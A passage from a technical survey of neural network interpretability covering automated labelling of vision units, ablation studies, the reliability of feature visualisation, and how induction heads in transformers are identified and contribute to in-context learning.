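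Fel and colleagues conclude that the many curve features in a sparse autoencoder are an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. If so, Gorton's new features are further samples from a continuous range, and there was no definite number of missing detectors to find. But the block-sparse method also makes an assumption, that each concept occupies a small space of several dimensions. On artificial data built to fit that assumption, it recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each underlying structure, compared with about 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder. Real activations may not fit the assumption. The researchers also note that enough waves can describe any loop, and they compared their result with a random baseline to rule out that explanation.

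The ten neurons are harder to dismiss as an artefact. InceptionV1 applies its cut-off at zero to each of them separately, and the next layer has a separate set of weights for each, so their number is a fact about the network, however we describe the signal they carry. The evidence for what each neuron responds to is unaffected. The claim about the family should be reworded to say that layer 3b represents the orientation of curves around the full circle, and that each of the ten neurons Cammarata's team studied carries part of that representation.

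## Labelling the filters of a whole network and testing the labels

Cammarata's team spent months on ten filters and labelled over 800 photographs by hand to study one of them. That is too much work to repeat for every filter in a network. To survey a whole network, researchers instead take images already labelled with concepts, record where each filter responds, and name the filter after the concept that fits best. The label describes the filter's role, but measuring the filter's contribution takes a separate ablation experiment.

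### Scoring filters against a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced what was perhaps the first automated method for labelling single vision units. It has five steps:

1. Assemble images with labelled concepts. The team merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.
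2. Run every image through the network, and find the threshold that the filter's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the filter's channel to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels form the filter's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled pixels of each of 1,197 concepts.
5. Give the filter the name of the best-matching concept, provided the score is above 0.04.

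The score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If $M_k(x)$ is the mask of filter $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The sums run over all images that have labels of the same category as $c$, such as objects.

Suppose these images contain a million pixels, of which the filter's mask covers 5,000 and lamps cover 8,000, with an overlap of 1,500. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,500 = 11,500 pixels, and the IoU is 1,500 / 11,500 = 0.13, so the filter counts as a lamp detector. It would also count with an overlap of only 510 pixels, which gives an IoU of 510 / 12,490 = 0.041. About nine tenths of its mask would then lie outside the lamps. That overlap is still over twelve times what chance would produce, so the label carries some information, but much less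 than the words "lamp detector" suggest. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off alters the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports comparisons between networks but not the label of any particular filter.

The fixed threshold can also prevent a filter from getting the label for a common concept. If sky covered 200,000 of the million pixels, a filter that responded only to sky could score at most 5,000 / 200,000 = 0.025, so it would not get the label.

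To check the labels, the team showed paid online raters the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They included only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human descriptions in a second round. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden had too few words for the layer's simple patterns. Network Dissection can only assign labels from its list, so a filter whose concept is missing gets no label or the nearest one available. It labelled one filter "crosswalk" that a person had described as "horizontal lines". The high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1 would be hard to find this way, because a list compiled in advance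 is unlikely to include their pattern.

The team also tested whether it makes sense to label single filters. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaced each channel with a weighted combination of all the original ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Concepts therefore match single filters far more often than they match arbitrary combinations of filters. Carefully chosen combinations might still match concepts better than single filters do, as Gorton's curve features suggest.

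### Removing units from a scene classifier

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) went beyond labelling units to measuring their contributions. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Instead of hand-labelled pixels, they used a second network to mark the concepts in each photograph, which extended the list to 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, as well as other concepts. Unit 150 matched aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not a training label. Its IoU was only 9%, but a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, so a unit with a low IoU can still be a good detector.

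For each kind of scene, the researchers set each unit's output to zero in turn, without retraining, and measured how much worse the network became at telling that scene from all the others. They ranked the units by this drop in performance on the training photographs, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on photographs not used for training or ranking. The four top-ranked units for ski resorts had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

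| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resorts against other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without its top 20 units for ski resorts, the network could barely recognise them, and with only those 20 it recognised them almost as well as before. Removing the 20 hardly affected most other scenes. Accuracy over all scenes fell by 0.7 percentage points, and ski resorts can account for at most 0.27 of those, so other scenes must have lost a little accuracy too. The same pattern held across classes, and removing the top 20 units for each class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

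This experiment ranked units by the damage from removing them, not by their labels, so it shows that a few units carry most of the layer's evidence for a scene. The top-ranked units for ski resorts have apt labels, which is suggestive, but a test of the labels would have to choose units by label and then measure the effect of removing them. Bau and colleagues ran that test on a generative adversarial network, which produces pictures instead of classifying them. They removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees, and the area of trees in generated pictures of churches fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

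In classifiers, a unit's concept scores also help to predict its contribution. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* describes a statistical model that used a unit's scores for all the concepts to predict which of 365 scene classes would lose the most accuracy if the unit were removed. Trained on units from three copies of AlexNet, the model was right for 38.67% of the units in two other copies. That is far better than chance, though the model was wrong for most units.

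### Why selective units need not matter more

Morcos and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that a unit's selectivity for one class hardly predicted how much removing it hurt the network. In their networks for small colour photographs, removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but this relationship came mostly from the early layers. In later layers, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

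The two studies chose units differently and measured different outputs. Bau and colleagues searched for the units whose removal most hurt performance on one class, so they would find important units if there were any. Morcos and colleagues sorted units by selectivity and measured the drop in overall performance, which is small when a unit matters for only a few classes. In the AlexNet study, removing a unit that responded to beds cut accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

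Class selectivity is also different from responding to a clear concept. In a network with ten classes, a unit that fires equally for five of them and never for the rest scores (1 − 4/9) / (1 + 4/9) = 0.38, even if it responds only to fur. Removing it could reduce accuracy on all five classes, and so lower average accuracy more than removing a unit that responds to a single class. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as fur.

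*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports that in AlexNet, too, removing the more selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing the others. But removing the five units whose loss most hurt accuracy on a class lowered that accuracy by about 28%, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

Training methods also matter. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, lowers the selectivity of single units. The convolutional networks in their main analysis used it. The AlexNet study found that it makes single units less important to particular classes. The share of a class's accuracy that depends on a few units may therefore vary a good deal between networks.

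### When the picture misrepresents the unit

Morcos and colleagues also warned that searching for a single unit's ideal input could mislead researchers. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how far such feature visualisations can be trusted. They first built networks in which the visualisations are wrong.

Researchers added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during a visualisation, with 99.49% accuracy. The classifier's output controls a new unit, which copies a unit that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph and one that responds to doughnuts during a visualisation. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although the unit does not respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers gave every unit in the last layer another unit's picture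 in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Optimised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers used this to make a second alteration, without a classifier, by adding a term to each unit's output that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the range seen in photographs. Optimising an image for any of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

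These networks show that feature visualisation is a poor way to audit a model whose developer might have something to hide, but not that the pictures mislead in ordinary networks. To examine that, Geirhos and colleagues visualised the last-layer units of an unaltered InceptionV1, each of which stands for a known class. They then compared the activations that each picture caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and then rose. The network therefore processes a picture optimised for "cat" differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the cat unit.

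They also proved a limit on what the extremes of a function can reveal. Suppose a researcher knows the inputs that give a unit's highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and uses some rule to predict its activation on every other input. For any rule, there is a function $f$ with the same extremes for which the prediction $\hat f$ satisfies

$$\max_x |f(x) - \hat f(x)| \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

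The researcher could do as well by always guessing the midpoint, even if they know that $f$ belongs to a neural network. This worst-case result applies to visualisation used alone, and other evidence about the unit can rule out many of the functions that share its extremes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

This objection does not affect most of the evidence on curve detectors, because the hand-labelled photographs, the rotated photographs, the drawn curves and angles, and the tuning of the hand-built circuit do not rely on optimised images. Drawn curves are also artificial, so a network might in principle treat them differently from photographs, but the rotated photographs gave a consistent result. The objection does apply to the optimised pictures of curves, including those made with the diversity term. It also applies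 to the drawings that Cammarata's team used to explain why clocks excite a curve detector and to argue that the neuron had responded to curves that the labeller missed. The check by Geirhos and colleagues used only last-layer units, so it is not direct evidence that any of these pictures are wrong.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

More recent methods use language models to propose labels, so they don't need a complete list of concepts. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) does this by trial and error. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that score highly for the unit and five chosen at random. A language model suggests a new concept based on the names and their scores, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of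 the best concepts, and the method keeps the highest-scoring label.

For one unit, the first candidates included "pool table", but the winning label was "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the winning labels were absent from the starting vocabulary. The method still depends on that vocabulary, and it missed a unit for graduation attire because none of the initial names suggested it. It also cannot test a concept that the image generator cannot draw.

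The researchers also used an image editor to erase the labelled object from photographs. Erasing a volcano or a steam train brought the corresponding unit's activation close to zero. This is better evidence than a collection of matching photographs, because the rest of the scene stays the same. The editor sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced artifacts, so a failed test didn't always mean the label was wrong.

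### How to score a description

Which labelling method seems better depends heavily on the score used to compare them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. They imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit fires for the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
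|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", nor the second "pet" from "dog". The Network Dissection team asked people whether a label fit the images that activated a unit most. This amounts to using the first measure, and it doesn't test how the unit responds to other images that fit the label.

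Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on scores that measure how well a description fits a unit. Both start from the correct concept for the unit. The first deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The second adds as many false labels, which imitates a description that is too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of 18 scores in use or proposed, only five passed both, including IoU and the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept.

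Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a concept and a description wrongly covers 10 more, its accuracy is still 99.9%, while its IoU drops to 0.5. Scores based on generated pictures have another weakness, because pictures made from the word "dog" cannot show that a unit also responds to cats.

These problems affect the results for LINE. Its labels scored an average of 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of how well a unit separates generated pictures of the concept from other images. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.84. But that measure fails one of the two tests, and the benchmark used the same image generator as LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation across real photographs, using a vision-language model to judge how well each photograph fitted the label. LINE still came first overall, but its average correlation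 was only 0.047.

Correlations between labels and unit activations are also low when people judge whether the labelled concept is present. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared five labelling methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention heads and MLP layers. Raters marked which images contained the named concept, in a sample covering the whole range of activation. For the ResNet-50, the best method reached an average correlation of 0.18 from the human ratings alone, and 0.21 when the researchers combined them with a model's judgements. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variance in a unit's activation. Rater error may explain some of the low correlation, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial.

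The best method chose one concept from a fixed list, and it outperformed methods that let a language model write any description. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only one of the five fitted to the whole range of activations. The others concentrated on the strongest activations, which tends to produce a description such as "black cat" for a unit that responds most strongly to black cats but also responds to all other cats. In a preliminary comparison scored by a model, Network Dissection did poorly on both networks, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that units in the later layers of an ImageNet classifier respond to.

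A single concept may also not be enough to describe a polysemantic unit. One of the methods can describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. Its average correlation on the ResNet-50, by the model's scoring, rose from 0.18 with one concept per unit to 0.29 with about four.

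## Identifying an induction head and how it works

To label an attention head, a researcher must find which positions it reads from and how what it reads changes the output. Elhage and colleagues did both for the induction heads they found in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP neurons. If the current token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the head raises the logit of "Lovelace". If the current token is new, the head attends to the first token of the text and has almost no effect.

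### The query-key and output-value matrices

A head's attention weights come from scores. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ the residual stream at a position the head might read from, then

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, therefore determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what the head adds to the residual stream. If the head puts all its attention on position $j$, it adds $W_{OV}\, x_j$.

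Elhage and colleagues express $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ in terms of tokens. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns a token into its starting vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. The product $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ has one entry for every pair of tokens, giving the attention score between them. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the change in each token's logit when the head attends to a particular token. If this second product has large positive diagonal entries, attending to a token makes that same token more likely, so the head copies. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each product has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read through.

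### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the sequence A B C A, an induction head at the last position should attend to B, because B came after the earlier A. In a one-layer model, the residual stream at B's position holds only B's embedding and perhaps some information about its position. B's key therefore contains nothing about the A before it, so the attention score can reflect only how A and B tend to go together in the training data. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied copied tokens, but only to places where the training data made the copied token plausible. Such a model could repeat a common pairing of names, but nothing in this mechanism would lead it to repeat a pairing that was absent from its training data.

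Copying an arbitrary pair takes two moves of information, and the second depends on the first. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies across the token it finds. If $e(t_j)$ is the embedding of the token at position $j$, the residual stream there becomes approximately

$$x_j \approx e(t_j) + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1}).$$

The induction head's score for that position then includes the term

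$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1}),$$

which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the product of the two matrices gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to whatever came after the earlier occurrence. The two heads can't share a layer, because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has written to it.

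Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Q-composition it enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the values, which are the vectors $W_V x_j$ that the later head copies. They also note that models with position embeddings in the residual stream can instead implement induction by doing arithmetic on positions.

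### A worked example

Suppose the model has read A B C A and an induction head is computing its output at the fourth position. The matching position scores 4 and the other three score 0.

| Position | Token | Information from the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | A came before | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | B came before | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | C came before | 0 | 0.017 |

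Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^0$ is 1, position 2 receives 54.6 / 57.6, or 94.8%, of the attention. Suppose that giving a token all the attention would raise its logit by 5 and leave the other logits unchanged. The head then raises the logit of B by 0.948 × 5 = 4.74. It raises the logit of A, which occurs twice, by 0.17, and the logit of C by 0.09.

If all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary had equal logits beforehand, this would increase the probability of B more than a hundredfold, from 0.00002 to about 0.0023, but B would still be an unlikely next token. A confident prediction of B needs a stronger effect from this head or contributions from other components.

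Longer texts also require higher scores. With one match among 1,000 positions, a score of 4 would attract only 5% of the attention, and the head would need a score of almost 10 to keep 95%.

### Checking the mechanism in the weights

If the proposed mechanism is right, the matrix an induction head uses to compare the current token with earlier ones should favour identical tokens, and its output-value matrix should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions using eigenvalues. If a matrix $M$ maps tokens to logits and $Mv = \lambda v$ with $\lambda > 0$, the combination of tokens $v$ raises the logits of those same tokens. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive.

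The test could have failed, because the researchers had picked out these heads for composing strongly with a previous-token head, and strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. However, positive eigenvalues show copying only on average, so a matrix can have them and still lower the logits of some tokens that the head attends to.

The original diagram of the connections between heads was wrong because of a software bug. The corrected diagram confirmed that the previous-token head was important, but showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit therefore needs at least two heads, but trained models can use more.

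Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended this measure of composition to every possible connection in several models. For K-composition, the strength of the connection is

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head, number 11 in layer 4, had the strongest K-composition with every one of the five known induction heads. Wang recovered this wiring without running the model on any text, which is good evidence that the two-head mechanism exists outside toy models. However, the weights show only which heads can communicate, and experiments on activations are needed to find out which connections the model uses.

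### The induction score

Analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers, so most researchers identify induction heads by their attention. They feed the model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice and measure how much attention each head puts where an induction head should. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the score as

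$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} A_{N+k,\; k+1}.$$

For the sequence A B C A B C, $N$ is 3 and the formula averages two attention weights, one from the second A (position 4) to the first B (position 2) and one from the second B to the first C. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct earlier token scores 1. With 50 tokens repeated once, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

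The tokens are random because ordinary text contains many patterns that could produce the same attention. A head might attend from "Ada" to "Lovelace" because the two names often occur together in the training data. In a random sequence, the only reason to attend to a particular earlier token is its place in the repeated pattern. Elhage and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest test for an induction head, because the input looks nothing like the training data. The induction heads they studied passed it on sequences repeated three times.

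Induction scores from different experiments may not be comparable. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated 50 random tokens, while Bajaj and colleagues repeated 1,000 common tokens. The head in the worked example, which gives a match an attention score of 4 and everything else 0, would have an induction score of about 0.43 on the shorter prompt and 0.04 on the longer one.

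No natural score separates induction heads from other heads. Following earlier work, Yin and Steinhardt counted the top 2% of heads in each model as induction heads. That gives about three heads out of 144 in GPT-2 small, where Wang counts five, and about 20 out of 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B. A percentage cut-off always selects some heads, even in a one-layer model, which can't have induction heads.

The highest-scoring heads may not stand out from the rest. Bajaj and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and report that the average score across each model's heads was between 0.26 and 0.54, with standard deviations of only 0.05 to 0.14. These averages are surprisingly high, since a head with an unrelated role should score close to zero. If they are right, any cut-off in these models separates heads that behave quite similarly on this test.

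### Attention without the expected effect

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as a head that does two things on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The induction score measures only prefix matching.

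Olsson and colleagues found heads in large models that attend to the right token, as induction heads do, but lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call these anti-induction heads. A test based only on attention could count them as induction heads, although they have the opposite effect on the output.

A head can also attend like an induction head while passing on different information. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small predicts the final "John" in a sentence where John and Mary go to a store and Mary then gives some milk to John. At the second "Mary", some heads attend to the word after the first "Mary", as induction heads do. But later heads in this circuit use the output of those heads as a signal of where the repeated name occurred.

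*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) describes the prefix-matching score as observational and adds an ablation test. The model reads a random pattern A B C and then, after a gap, A B. The test sets only that head's output to zero and measures how the logit of C changes. If the logit falls, the head was helping the model continue the pattern.

Huang selected heads by log-probability because accuracy could hide the effect of ablating a head, as it would on Huang's arithmetic questions. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the answers right on the copying task, so ablating a head could considerably lower the probability it gave the right answers without changing any of its answers.

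Bajaj and colleagues ablated high-scoring heads on a different prompt, 500 words in random order followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They measured the probability of the word that had followed the repeated word the first time. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.0042 with only the top-scoring head ablated and 0.0002 with the top 100 ablated. Ablating random heads raised the probability in seven of the eight models.

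In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, however, ablating the top 100 heads hardly changed the probability, which was only about 0.0006 before ablation. Llama's average induction score was higher than Qwen's, so the scores did not predict which model would copy more. The score is measured on a long repeated passage, so a single repeated word may be too weak a cue for Llama's heads.

### Why several induction heads form

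In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads depend on each other in a network small enough for them to test every pair of heads. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each input showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network could find the answer only by using the labels shown earlier in the same input.

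Early in training, the network learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Then its loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99%. At the same time, all eight heads in the second layer began to attend more to the correct label than to the wrong one, some much more strongly than others.

Ablating any one of these heads had almost no effect, except for the strongest, Head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. The heads add their effects to the same output, so the others can make up for the loss of one, and ablating one head at a time understates what each can do. Singh and colleagues therefore also switched off every second-layer head but one. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Head 2 alone reached 75%, although ablating it had made practically no difference.

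The network doesn't need several induction heads to solve the task. When Singh and colleagues trained it with only one second-layer head active, it still achieved near-perfect accuracy, whichever head they chose, but took longer, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning. They may do this because later heads learn to correct mistakes that earlier ones still make, but the evidence is mixed. Heads 1 and 5 made almost no errors in copying two labels that Head 3 often got wrong, which fits this explanation. However, Head 2 did worse than usual on the inputs that Head 3 got wrong, which suggests that those inputs were simply harder.

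The connections between the layers were also redundant. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and one supported three. The other five first-layer heads also mattered, but in a different way. Singh and colleagues showed this by ablating groups of first-layer heads while keeping either the second layer's attention weights or its values as they were before the ablation.

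| First-layer heads ablated | Accuracy with attention weights held | Accuracy with values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads thus mainly affect where the induction heads read, while the other five affect what they copy. The standard description of an induction circuit omits the effect on what is copied, which Elhage and colleagues had found to be small in their two-layer model.

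Singh and colleagues also studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They fixed parts of the circuit at perfect performance throughout training and observed how the network learned the rest. This separated three parts that the network has to learn: copying the previous token forward, matching the current token to it, and copying the label to the output. The network learned smoothly when only one part was left, but when several were left, its loss plateaued and then dropped. Increasing the number of characters made matching slower to learn, and increasing the number of labels did the same for label copying.

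This was a small network trained on an artificial task, but GPT-2 small shows a similar gap between the heads that researchers identify and the heads that contribute to the behavior. Wang gave it the same sequence of 128 random tokens twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy than the first. Fixing the outputs of the five known induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Wang also selected a group of 30 heads, including those five, from the weights alone. Fixing their outputs in the same way removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. The other 25 heads may not all be induction heads, since disrupting heads that supply the circuit's input would also stop the copying.

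### Other heads identified in similar ways

The two matrices can also reveal heads with other roles. McDougall and colleagues used them to study head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which they call a copy-suppression head. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict a repeat of "love". The head attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas this head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token that the model is about to predict. On repeated random tokens, both can attend to the same place.

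The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions on ordinary web text with the change from ablating the head's direct effect on the output. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does. This is stronger evidence for a general role than a test on repeated random tokens, because it uses the kind of text the model was trained on and measures how much the description leaves unexplained.

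Induction heads can do more than the simple rule suggests. If a text has mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, attending to what followed "San" earlier doesn't determine which name should come next. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of ambiguity in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, using random tokens arranged in repeating chunks so that the correct next token depended on the current chunk. Over the course of the prompt, induction heads in the later layers of Qwen2.5 models learned to attend to the right continuation. Those in earlier layers attended to all the continuations, whether or not they fit the current chunk.

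Saanum and colleagues traced this ability to heads they call context-matching heads. A simple classifier could tell from these heads' output whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. One of the heads attended only to the preceding token, so anyone looking only at its attention pattern would have labelled it a "previous-token head". When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those in the right context. The ablated head was therefore passing on more than the identity of the previous token.

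Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a similar circuit that carries forward an operation instead of a token. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that were one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked it to continue with 3+3. With 16 examples, the model gave the answer that fit the pattern (7 for 3+3) 86% of the time. In the circuit they propose, one set of heads records, at the position of each example's answer, that the answer differs from the expected sum. *Function-induction heads* in later layers then read from those positions and add one to the new answer.

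To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt of correct sums. The model then went back to ordinary addition and gave the correct sum every time, such as 6 for 3+3. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. Because the new outputs came from correct sums, the experiment shows that these heads carry the difference between the two kinds of prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would behave without them.

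The heads add one jointly, each doing a different part. One raises the logit of the number that is one more than the correct sum, another lowers the logit of the correct sum, and a third raises the logits of all larger digits. Ye and colleagues found similar heads in three other models. In Llama 2 7B, these heads were in layers 29 to 31. The function vector heads that earlier researchers had identified, which carry a representation of the task, are before layer 20.

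## Measuring what induction heads contribute to in-context learning

In-context learning is improvement from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Copying a repeated phrase is a simple form of it. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, which do this copying, might also be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. Their hypothesis allows for approximate matches, so if an earlier passage resembled the current one, the head would predict something similar to what came next there. A head that matched meanings could help translate a sentence by following the original word by word.

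Testing how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning requires a measure of in-context learning and interventions on the heads. Researchers have used two measures under the same name, and they give different results.

### Two measures with the same name

Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts the 50th and the 500th token of a text. If $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$, meaning the average negative log-probability of the correct token, the improvement is

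$$D = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

They subtracted in the opposite order and called the result the "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and recommended the name *token-loss difference*. In trained models with at least two layers, this difference is about 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the correct token's probability is typically $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

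The other measure is accuracy on few-shot tasks. The prompt contains worked examples and a new question, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to answer "Cairo". In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) call a task *abstractive* if its answer does not appear in the prompt, as here, and *extractive* if it does. Literal copying cannot solve an abstractive task, but it can greatly improve the token-loss difference, because names and phrases recur in ordinary documents.

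Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the measures differ, and chose token-loss difference because it does not depend on a selection of tasks. They also found that it was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens, so it cancels out in the subtraction. Few-shot ability is much greater in large models, so token-loss difference is unlikely to reflect it.

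### Six lines of evidence

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers throughout training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The table gives the researchers' own ratings of their evidence.

| Line of evidence | Type | Small models | Full-scale models |
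|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when token-loss difference jumps | Correlational | Medium | Medium |
| An architecture that makes induction easier moves the jump | Causal, but indirect | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating induction heads lowers token-loss difference | Causal | Strong, but medium for a majority contribution in models with MLP layers | No ablations |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | Examples | Not rated | Plausibility only |
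| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Theoretical | Strong for some contribution, weak or unrated for a majority | Medium for some contribution, unrated for a majority |
| Small and large models develop in similar ways | Analogy | Not applicable | Analogy only |

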